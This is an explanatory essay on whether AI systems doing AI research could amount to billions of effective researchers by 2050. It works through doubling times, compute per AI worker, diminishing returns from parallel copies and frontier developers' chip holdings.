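# The doubling time of AI research labour and the prospect of billions of effective researchers by 2050

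## The claim and the terms it uses

Leading AI companies already use their own AI systems for part of their AI research, especially writing code. If the amount of research work such systems can do keeps doubling at a fixed interval, by 2050 it could equal the work of billions of human researchers. An effective researcher, the unit used in this claim, is the amount of AI research work that one additional human researcher would contribute working remotely.

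A small example shows how the number gets so large. Suppose AI systems do the work of 10,000 effective researchers today, and suppose that figure doubles every 18 months. Twenty-four years contain 16 such intervals, and 2 multiplied by itself 16 times is 65,536, so the total at the end is about 655 million. One more doubling takes it to 1.3 billion. In general, with a starting number $N_0$ and a doubling time $d$, the number after a time $t$ is

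$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The 18-month doubling time is only an illustration. The starting figure of 10,000 researchers has slightly more basis. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). So the example starts when AI does about as much research as the whole human field.

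The figure of billions of effective researchers comes from compounding the doubling time, and no one in particular has forecast it. The nearest published forecast is of "digital minds", which are AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds that there could be billions of them by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. In its median projection, most are virtual friends, personal secretaries and computer-game characters. Virtual researchers are one category among many, and Shiller thinks the case for counting them as minds is weak, since good research may not need a lasting personality. The forecast could therefore come true with few researchers among the digital minds, or fail even if AI systems that Shiller leaves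 out do an enormous amount of research.

### What AI research consists of, and what it runs on

AI research is the work of making AI systems better. A researcher might have the idea, for example, that a model will learn faster if its training examples come in a different order. The researcher writes the code to test this, trains one small model the old way and another the new way, and compares their scores. The researcher then analyses whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model. Most ideas fail at some stage of this process. Nearly all of the work happens on a computer, and 80,000 Hours cites this, along with clear measures of success and the lack of regulatory barriers, as a reason AI research may be easier to automate than many other jobs.

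It also uses a great deal of computing, which the field calls compute and measures either in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in numbers of some standard chip. Developers use training compute to produce a model and inference compute to run the finished model, whether for a customer or as an AI researcher inside the company. They use experiment compute to test research ideas, as with the pair of small models above. An AI researcher runs on inference compute but needs experiment compute to test its ideas, so doubling the supply of AI researchers does not by itself double the chips available for their experiments.

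Large numbers of AI workers are possible because a developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as the chips allow. *Train once, deploy many*, by the research group Epoch AI, builds a small economic model on this fact. Output depends on the compute used for training and the compute used to run the trained model, called inference compute. It is proportional to inference compute, so doubling that doubles the output from the same trained model. A developer can also trade one for the other, using more compute in training to get the same performance with less at run time, or the reverse.

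### Why a model of fixed ability gets cheaper to run

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find better training methods, data or model designs. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the compute needed to train a model to a given level was falling about threefold a year. The physical compute used in the largest training runs was meanwhile growing about 4.5-fold a year. Together, these rates mean that effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for gains in efficiency, was growing about 13.5-fold a year. These figures date from early 2025, and the efficiency estimate rests on older historical data.

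The same progress reduces the computing needed to run a model. A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, and the computing it takes to produce each token (a word or piece of a word) is roughly proportional to the length of the list. If better methods fit the same ability into a shorter list, each token takes less computing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the prices of two models. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a model with 175 billion parameters, which scored 64.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. By early 2025 Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and scored 73.0, cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold drop. The difference in size accounts for a factor of about 22. The remaining factor of about 23 must have other causes, such as cheaper chips and better software for serving the model. Some of it may be thinner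 profit margins, which 80,000 Hours mentions as a possible cause of falling prices in general, so the price drop probably overstates the gain in efficiency. The comparison also relies on one exam, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in their ability to do research.

The compute needed to run a model does not necessarily fall as fast as the compute needed to train it. When developers scale parameters and training data together, a model half the size takes about a quarter of the training compute, so a fourfold gain in training efficiency gives only a twofold gain in running efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse include this calculation in a note, but their headline figures use the more generous assumption that running efficiency improves one-for-one with training efficiency.

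Even at the slower rate, the effect lets the number of AI researchers grow on a fixed stock of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates from training efficiency that the number of copies each chip can run has grown more than threefold a year over the past five years. At exactly threefold a year, hardware that runs 10 million AI workers today would run 270 million of the same ability in three years.

### Where the idea comes from

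The idea that AI might do AI research is as old as the field. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might help to write its own programs, and in 1966 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff estimated when it might happen. One of the paper's milestones was the point at which there would be as many human-level AIs as computer scientists, a number Solomonoff took to be 10,000. Liu's summary, which has the same title, dates this to between 2011 and 2065, with AI greatly surpassing the human scientific community 11 years later.

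Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes, reached a very large number with no doubling time at all. Karnofsky assumed that the first human-level AI system would take $10^{30}$ operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run. Dividing one by the other gives $10^{16}$ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of running time. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, adjusted to fit a system that arrives around 2036, and both are very uncertain. The result moves in step with them: if running the system took ten times as much compute and nothing else changed, there would be 30 million copies. (Karnofsky adds that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give a higher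 count.)

These copies are workers of every kind, including researchers. Karnofsky then raises the number to "billions or more", once the copies earn money that pays for more hardware, but gives no date. Later versions also count workers of every kind. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expects the resources that train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. 80,000 Hours cites an economic model from Epoch AI in which there are 500 billion AI workers 15 years after AI can first do a tenth of economically important tasks. That is much larger than the number in the claim, but it covers labour across the whole economy.

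### The human baseline

The world had roughly 12 million human researchers in 2023. This estimate multiplies a world population of about 8.1 billion by the newest official figure, 1,486 researchers per million people, from the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The rate was 1,141 per million in 2015. Researchers are counted in full-time equivalents, which UNEP's *Researchers, full-time equivalents* (2024) defines so that a person who spends 30% of their time on research adds 0.3, and doctoral students who do research are included. An older total of 8.8 million, which Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021) took from UNESCO, is for 2018. The round figure of 10 million that 80,000 Hours uses is extrapolated from that total and now looks somewhat low.

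The number of researchers grew by 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth of effective human research effort at no more than 4% a year, and point out that population growth, now about 1% and declining, must eventually limit it. At 4%, the number of researchers doubles about every 18 years and would grow from 12 million in 2023 to 35 million in 2050. At 4.4%, it would reach 38 million, so the choice of rate matters little. At either rate, the number would stay below a billion until at least the 2120s.

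If there are to be billions of effective researchers by 2050, AI has to supply nearly all of them. It might be able to because, as Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out, chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow.

The world's 12 million researchers work in every field from chemistry to history, and only a small fraction of them work on AI. A billion effective researchers would be some 80 times that total workforce, and at least 100,000 times the 10,000 or fewer people who work on frontier AI. The second comparison is the relevant one if all of the labour goes into AI research.

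### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the case for billions by 2050 has five premises:

1. It makes sense to count AI research work in human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse do so informally, by asking how many remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much.
2. There is a known starting number.
3. That number doubles at a known interval.
4. The interval stays the same until 2050.
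5. Hardware can carry the growth, which means that there will be enough chips, electricity and money to run so many AI researchers.

The projected total is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting number. If AI does the work of 1,000 effective researchers today instead of 10,000, reaching the total in the example takes a little over three more doublings, or about five years. But if the doubling time is two years instead of 18 months, the same 24 years end with 41 million effective researchers, hardly more than human growth alone would give. Estimates of the doubling time differ by much more than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, which would mean doubling in under three months.

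Premise 4 requires the trend to hold steady for much longer than the period covered by studies of these trends. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the growth in compute, investment and energy use can probably continue to 2030, and names chip or power shortages, tighter regulation and a change in investor sentiment as credible reasons why it might not. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on power and other inputs, likely within a decade. At least half of the period to 2050 falls outside both forecasts. The doubling time could also get shorter, since AI systems that do AI research may speed up the progress that multiplies them, and Epoch AI lists substantial automation of research as something that could break the trend.

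Premises 4 and 5 depend on each other. The example requires a 65,536-fold increase. Better algorithms can provide part of it without new chips, and the rest has to come from hardware.

All five premises concern the amount of labour, so they could all hold without AI progress speeding up in proportion. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of compute for experiments, not of researchers, holds AI companies back. It cites a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. This is one person's guess, and it doesn't cover the effect of having ten times the researchers with the same compute. But if the magazine is right about the shortage, many of the additional AI researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse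 are much more optimistic about the overall effect, but they also expect it to vary with the cost of experiments. They expect abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science a great deal, and particle physics or drug development much less.

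## What an effective researcher is

The number of effective researchers is the number of extra people a world without frontier AI would need to match the research that AI systems do in ours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts AI and human research effort as equal when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. With 12 million human researchers in the world, AI reaches that point at 12 million effective researchers. Reaching a billion takes a little over six more doublings.

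An effective researcher is a unit of contribution, so a running copy of a model that produces nothing useful adds nothing to the count, and a very good one may add hundreds. If the world hired another 12 million human researchers, many would repeat each other's work, and AI systems would only have to match the work that wasn't duplicated.

### Copies, speed and quality

A simple way to estimate the number is to multiply three things:

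$$\text{effective researchers} \approx \text{copies} \times \text{speed} \times \text{quality}$$

Speed is how many hours of human work one copy does in an hour. Quality is the value of that work compared with the same amount from a human researcher. Two million copies working at ten times human speed, with work half as valuable, count as 10 million effective researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect a "larger, smarter, and faster" research workforce, which corresponds to the same three factors of number, quality and speed.

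A developer can use gains from better algorithms and more chips to run more copies of a model, make the model smarter, or let each copy think for longer. In their baseline, MacAskill and Moorhouse put all these gains into extra copies. They think this underestimates the growth in research effort, because a given number of smarter AI researchers will often get far more done than twice as many of the old ones.

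The product is only a first approximation. It counts ten copies at normal speed the same as one copy at ten times the speed, and it implies that enough copies can make up for any lack of quality. It also doesn't account for tasks that the copies can't do at all.

### Four measures that move separately

When people say that AI systems are becoming more capable researchers, they may mean any of four things:

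- **The number of copies** is how many AI researchers are running at once.
- **Labour uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies the research work that a person or team gets done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it through a choice. A company has an uplift of four if it would be equally happy to give up all its AI tools in return for staff who each did four hours' work in every hour.
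- **The level of the best single system** is how good one copy is at research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the term "superhuman AI researcher" for a very high level. A company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI.
- **The pace of AI progress** is how fast new models improve on old ones.

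If a company running 20,000 copies of a model doubles the chips it runs them on, it can run 40,000 copies. The level of its best system stays the same, and labour uplift hardly changes if the staff already had more AI output than they could check. If the company then switches to a better model that takes twice as much computing to run, the number of copies falls back to 20,000, but the level of the best system rises, and labour uplift might double from two to four. The pace of progress would rise less, from about 1.3 times the normal rate to about 1.75 times by a rough formula from Redwood Research, because it also depends on chips for experiments and training.

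This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold pace of progress is a much bigger change than staff being 1.7 times as productive. The 1.7 is their reading of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies' own reporting mixes several kinds of measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers staff use of AI agents, where researchers spend their time, lines of code changed and experiments run, none of which is a count of effective researchers.

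### Ten days in one, or a team of ten

A tenfold increase in a researcher's labour could mean that the researcher works ten times as fast, or that they have become the equivalent of a team of ten. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tentatively puts the labour uplift at Anthropic at about ten, using the first meaning. Cotra describes a researcher in a "time warp bubble" who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, and so thinks, reads, types and talks ten times as fast as before. Cotra warns against imagining that each researcher has become a team of ten.

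Suppose a project has ten steps, each needing a day's thought. The researcher in the bubble finishes it in one outside day. A team of ten needs about ten days, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The team can try ten versions of each step, which helps, but its members then have to compare results and agree on which version to keep. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

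Getting more work from the same people by speeding them up is usually called adding serial labour, and adding more people is called adding parallel labour. Redwood Research considers multiplying parallel labour much less useful than multiplying serial labour by the same factor. Cotra goes further and doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much.

Making a researcher faster doesn't speed up the chips that run its experiments. To a researcher working at ten times normal speed, a one-day training run is like a ten-day wait, so a very fast researcher may spend most of its time waiting.

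### What a billion parallel researchers amount to

Economists often describe the losses from parallel work with a power below 1. If $N$ researchers work side by side, their useful labour is

$$L = N^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

where $L$ is in researchers working without any duplication. With an assumed power of 0.5, doubling the workforce adds only 41% to its useful labour, and a billion researchers count as about 32,000.

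| Researchers in parallel | Useful labour, power 0.5 | Useful labour, power 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (about the number of people in frontier AI) | 100 | 1,000 |
| 12 million (all human researchers) | 3,500 | 200,000 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 5.6 million |

Today's 12 million human researchers duplicate work too, and at the same power they count as only 3,500, which is the figure to compare with the 32,000. A billion researchers would therefore supply about nine times as much useful labour as the whole human research workforce, with 83 times as many researchers.

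The right power is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, so that 100 times as many researchers produce about a 30-fold speed-up. They suggest the power might be closer to 1 for AI, because every copy of a model is equally able. When a field takes on more human researchers, the newcomers tend to be less able than the existing ones, and by one estimate this explains about half of the apparent loss from duplication.

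The formula changes how speed should count. Ten million copies at ten times human speed come to 100 million when multiplied out. But speed is serial labour, so it belongs outside the power. At 0.5, ten million copies have the useful labour of about 3,200 researchers, and running ten times as fast makes that 32,000, which is what a billion people would supply. By the definition of the unit, then, these ten million copies are a billion effective researchers. At a power of 0.75, they are about 215 million. (Both figures assume that the copies duplicate work as much as people do and never wait for an experiment.)

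Trammell objects to the formula itself, because it implies that a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead proposes a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and recombining work raise the ceiling, but research has to produce those tools too. Anthropic is developing one such tool, agent teams, in which many AI agents coordinate on one project. If the ceiling is real, researchers added beyond it contribute nothing, and a billion "effective researchers" may do no more useful work than a hundred million.

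Experiments with large teams of AI agents show diminishing returns. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of agents, all running the same model, had six hours to reproduce existing software. On one program, a single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, a 128-agent team's passed 51%, and a 1,024-agent team's passed 55%. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found diminishing returns when it gave 24-hour tasks to teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents. These scores can't be converted into a value for the power, because the last few tests may be much harder to pass than the first. Very large teams can do important work, since a group of around 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but nobody has reported how a group of 1,000 would have done.

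### A thousand identical copies

If a thousand copies of a model have the same instructions and files, and there is no randomness in how they choose words, they will all do the same work and together count as one effective researcher. In practice, models choose words partly at random and developers give the copies different tasks, so the count is higher than one. It may still be far below a thousand, because copies of one model share the same blind spots, while human researchers differ in training, background and temperament and catch each other's mistakes. Trammell illustrates this by suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

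Today's systems provide good evidence for this. In one experiment in *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents tried to improve the training of a small language model without seeing each other's work. Five of the six found the same first improvement within their first two experiments, and about a third of the budget went on duplicates. Sharing notes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents with shared notes that built the same two features within 13 minutes of each other, and the second version of each added nothing to the best score. The gain from extra copies also varies a lot by task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent by 21% on one task but had no advantage on another, an AI research task.

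One reply is to give the copies different prompts and roles. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared agents that worked alone, teams that shared their experience, and teams that also had specialised roles. Much of the work was speeding up programs that run on AI chips. In all seven comparisons, the teams with roles produced faster programs than the teams that only shared, by between 1% and 34%. The benefit looks smaller for research ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that a simulated community of AI scientists scored 5.24 for novelty, against 4.94 for a single agent. The survey also cites "Artificial Hivemind", a study that found that language models' ideas cluster in narrow regions, and suggests that adding agents may not fix this.

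Specialised training could make copies differ more than prompts can. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size, since a neural network is much easier to alter than a brain, but grants that AI teams today are much less varied than human ones. The third reply is about speed. If more copies would only repeat each other's work, a developer can use the computing power to let fewer copies think for longer. This doesn't make them more varied, but it gives each one more rounds of trying something and learning from the result.

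The similarity of copies also has an advantage. A new copy starts with everything the model knows, without years of education, and can take over another copy's code and records at once. The unit already allows for the effort people waste, so the count depends on whether copies waste more than people do. Suppose the power is 0.5 for people and 0.4 for copies. A billion copies then do the useful labour of about 4,000 researchers, which 16 million people could match. If the power for copies is 0.6, matching them would take 63 billion people. A formula stretched from one researcher to a billion cannot be trusted to give exact numbers, but these results show that the number of copies alone is a poor measure of their useful labour.

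### One system better than any human

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player, played a game against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to illustrate how higher ability can be worth a vast number of extra people. Voting is a poor way to combine expertise, and one game is weak evidence, but it's hard to believe that another hundred thousand voters would have changed the result.

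Some research may need a strong researcher whom no number of weaker ones could replace. In economists' usual growth models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

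The effective researcher works reasonably well as a unit for AI systems within the human range of ability. A research director could say roughly how many ordinary researchers they would give up to keep an outstanding one, and in some fields the answer might be in the hundreds. But if a system has ideas no human team would reach, no number of added people could make the same contribution, so the count is undefined. The part of its work that people could have done still gives a minimum count, but the system's level of ability has to be reported separately.

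### A system that does 95% of the tasks

It is hard to decide how many effective researchers to count for an AI system that can do nearly all of a researcher's job, and today's systems are closest to this case. Even the share of the work that AI does depends on what is measured. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, but by August they completed only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision.

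Neither percentage converts directly into labour. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives a labour uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double the total. Kwa rejects that possibility because code output could not then have more than doubled either. But this assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. A colleague, Nate Rush, thinks the real increase may be closer to 2.5-fold after allowing for wordier and unneeded code.

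Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research that such a workforce can do, however many AI copies there are:

$$R_{\max} = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of human researchers, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, describes how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 95% of the tasks. If no such substitution is possible ($\sigma = 0$), the limit is 20 times the human workforce, because all the people move to the remaining 5%. With 10,000 people in frontier AI, that is 200,000 effective researchers. At Tadepalli's value for $\sigma$, 0.61, the limit is about 2,170 times the human workforce, or 22 million effective researchers.

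So a billion copies, each as good as a person at the 95% of tasks it can do, would amount to far fewer than a billion effective researchers. At $\sigma = 0.61$, the model gives about 19 million for the copies and the 10,000 people together. If the same billion copies could do 99% of the tasks, the total would be about 390 million, roughly 20 times as many. These totals leave out duplicated work and any shortage of chips for experiments, and $\sigma$ is itself an estimate.

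### Which "billions" is meaningful

Running copies are the easiest thing to count, but a billion of them could amount to anything from a few hundred thousand effective researchers to many billions. The claim that there will be a billion effective researchers does not imply that progress will be a billion times faster, or that the researchers will never duplicate each other's work.

The version of the claim worth testing follows the definition in saying that AI contributes as much research as a billion additional human researchers would. This has a clear meaning as long as people could in principle have done the work. AI must be able to do very nearly the whole job, because if it can do only 95%, even unlimited copies fall far short in the example above. Ten million copies might be enough if they are fast. Estimates based on hardware usually give the number of copies at human speed, so using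 them to test the claim requires a further assumption about how fast, how good and how varied those copies are.

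## How many AI researchers today's hardware could run

To find out how many AI workers a stock of chips can run, divide the compute available by what each worker needs:

$$\text{AI workers doing research} = \frac{\text{compute for running models}}{\text{compute per AI worker}} \times \text{share used for research}$$

Outsiders can estimate how many chips the leading developers have to within a factor of about two, but reasonable estimates of the compute needed to run each AI worker differ by a factor of several hundred. The resulting number of workers must also be reduced to give a number of effective researchers, because these workers can do only what AI can already do.

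### Epoch AI's seven million

The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's calculation for OpenAI and its model GPT-5, based on 2025 figures. OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and used about 44% of it, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, to run finished models. Chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum speed when running a model, so Epoch AI assumes they run at 5% to 30% of it, which gives about $10^{25}$ operations a day.

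Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. On that basis, OpenAI could generate very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate based on usage is similar. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, which comes to 16 trillion tokens, assuming 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for business customers brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines the two approaches to get a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

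People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives the equivalent of 80 million workers, but only if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI also tries a conversion based on finished work. METR has timed skilled people on software tasks and given AI models the same tasks. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the result depends heavily on those tasks.

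A "worker" here is someone who works eight hours a day, so one copy running around the clock at human speed counts as three workers. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't imply that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees or researchers.

### Why other methods disagree

The methods can be compared by the number of H100-hours each needs for one hour of human work. The 480,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate supply 11.5 million chip-hours a day, and the 7 million workers, at eight hours a day each, supply 56 million hours of work. The median estimate is therefore about 0.2 H100-hours per hour of work.

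*Compute as People*, a post by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses prices to estimate that it takes 0.5 H100s to do the work of one person. In METR's tests, $80 of model use did about 13 hours of human work, or roughly $6 an hour. The post takes this to be half the cost of an hour on an H100 at Amazon's cloud service. The world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so by this estimate all its AI chips together could have done 8 million hours of human work every hour. There were about a billion human knowledge workers at the time.

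Both this calculation and Epoch AI's depend on METR's software tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The assumed chip price of about $12 an hour is also high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals in the low $2s an hour during 2024. At $2, the same $6 buys three H100-hours, and the world total falls to 1.3 million. That total is somewhat too low, because part of the $6 is the model developer's profit.

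Memory, as well as arithmetic, limits how many workers a chip can run. To produce each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the conversation so far. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, therefore counts workers by memory and memory speed. Dean imagines a specialised chip for 2027 and a model of 10 trillion parameters, which fills 5 of the chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. The remaining space holds the records of about 440 copies working at once, so 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. To get fast researchers like those described earlier, the developer could instead spread the model over each group of ten chips and run only ten copies per group, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output is about 15 times smaller because fewer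 copies share each reading of the parameters.

Dean's estimate for early 2027 is 300,000 copies running at roughly 20 times human thinking speed on the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, or 0.07 H100-hours per hour of human thought. This estimate looks too optimistic. Generating that many tokens with a 10-trillion-parameter model takes about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second, but 400,000 H100s can do at most $0.8 \times 10^{21}$ at 8-bit precision. Even if 4-bit arithmetic doubled that limit, the chips would have to run at over 85% of it, whereas Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30%.

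Another method starts with the computing done by a human brain, which may differ from what a language model needs to do the same job. If a brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second, a very uncertain figure, OpenAI's daily $10^{25}$ operations could run only about 115,000 brains continuously. That works out at four H100-hours per hour of work. The count is so low because the brain figure is hundreds of times higher than the roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second that GPT-5 needs to produce tokens at the speed of human thought.

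Karnofsky got his count of several hundred million copies by assuming that the chips used to train a model would then run copies of it. Tom Davidson applied the same method to GPT-4 and got about 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second. Estimates for later generations depend heavily on how much compute each copy needs. Davidson assumed that each generation has ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. Training then takes 100 times the compute, but running a copy takes only ten times as much, so the number of copies grows tenfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that the compute needed to run a copy stays the same, in which case the number grows 100-fold. After two generations, Davidson's assumption gives 30 million copies and Aschenbrenner's gives 3 billion.

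All these methods need an estimate of how many tokens an AI system uses to do a person's work, and the evidence on that is poor. The forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* originally assumed 140 million tokens for a workday's worth of labour, but its author cut this to about 10 million after seeing data on real use of Claude Opus 4.7. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents read about 29 million tokens in an eight-hour run and wrote only half a million, so most of the tokens an AI researcher uses may be ones it reads.

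Chips produce fewer tokens per second when each request has a longer input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens Nvidia's newest generation of chips, of which there were about 3.4 million worldwide at the end of 2025, could produce running a large open model. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the total is 20 billion tokens a second. It falls to 500 million, a fortieth as many, with 128,000 tokens of input, a realistic amount for an agent working through a large body of code.

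OpenAI's own use of agents suggests that agents doing real research use much more compute than GPT-5 did on METR's short tasks. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used over $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000, so the average was at least $940. That is about $300 for each agent workday, or $38 an hour. If half of this pays for chips at $2 an hour, an agent-hour uses nearly ten H100-hours. This can't be compared exactly with the other figures, because an agent may do several hours of human work in an hour, or none.

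| Method | H100-hours per hour of work |
|---|---|
| One model token equals one token of human thought | 0.02 |
| Dean's forecast for early 2027 | 0.07 |
| Epoch AI's median | 0.2 |
| *Compute as People* | 0.5 (or 3, at $2 per chip-hour) |
| Human brain at $10^{15}$ operations a second | 4 |
| OpenAI's research agents, August 2026 | about 10 per agent-hour |

Measuring the number directly would be better. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. This would establish how many agents the chips can run, but not how much work each one does.

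### The chips that frontier developers have now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and its documentation estimate how much compute, owned or rented, the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
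| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The OpenAI figure is fairly solid. The company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on an estimate in a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI rather than to things like choosing advertisements.

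The five companies together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents a year ago. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, which would roughly quadruple their computing capacity. If they met those forecasts, and Google DeepMind and Meta tripled theirs in line with the expected growth of the world's stock, those four now have about 19.5 million H100-equivalents. Adding the 1.1 million or so that SpaceXAI had in the middle of the year would bring the total to around 20 million.

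The figure could well be lower. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter, so reaching the 4.8 million implied by quadrupling requires either cheaper chips or very rapid growth in the autumn.

Epoch AI's digital-worker estimate, which comes to about 14.6 workers per H100-equivalent, can be applied to these holdings. OpenAI used about half its compute to run models in 2025, and Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's costs implies that Anthropic used about 40% ($2.7 billion, against $4.1 billion for research and training). If half of their chips ran models, the five developers could have run 45 million digital workers at the end of 2025 and could run about 150 million now. Carrying over the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate gives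 a range from 8 million to 6 billion.

The figure of 150 million is for workers with GPT-5's ability and token use. If a newer model uses ten times as much compute for the same hour of work, the chips can run 15 million workers. Better hardware and software for long agent sessions increase the number. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work.

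### From workers to effective researchers

Developers need most of these chips for training, experiments and serving customers. Dean's best guess is that a leading company used 4% of all its compute in 2026 to run AI systems for its own research, and that this will rise to only 6% in 2027. With a larger share, the company would have more AI researchers than its experiment compute could support. No developer has published the actual share.

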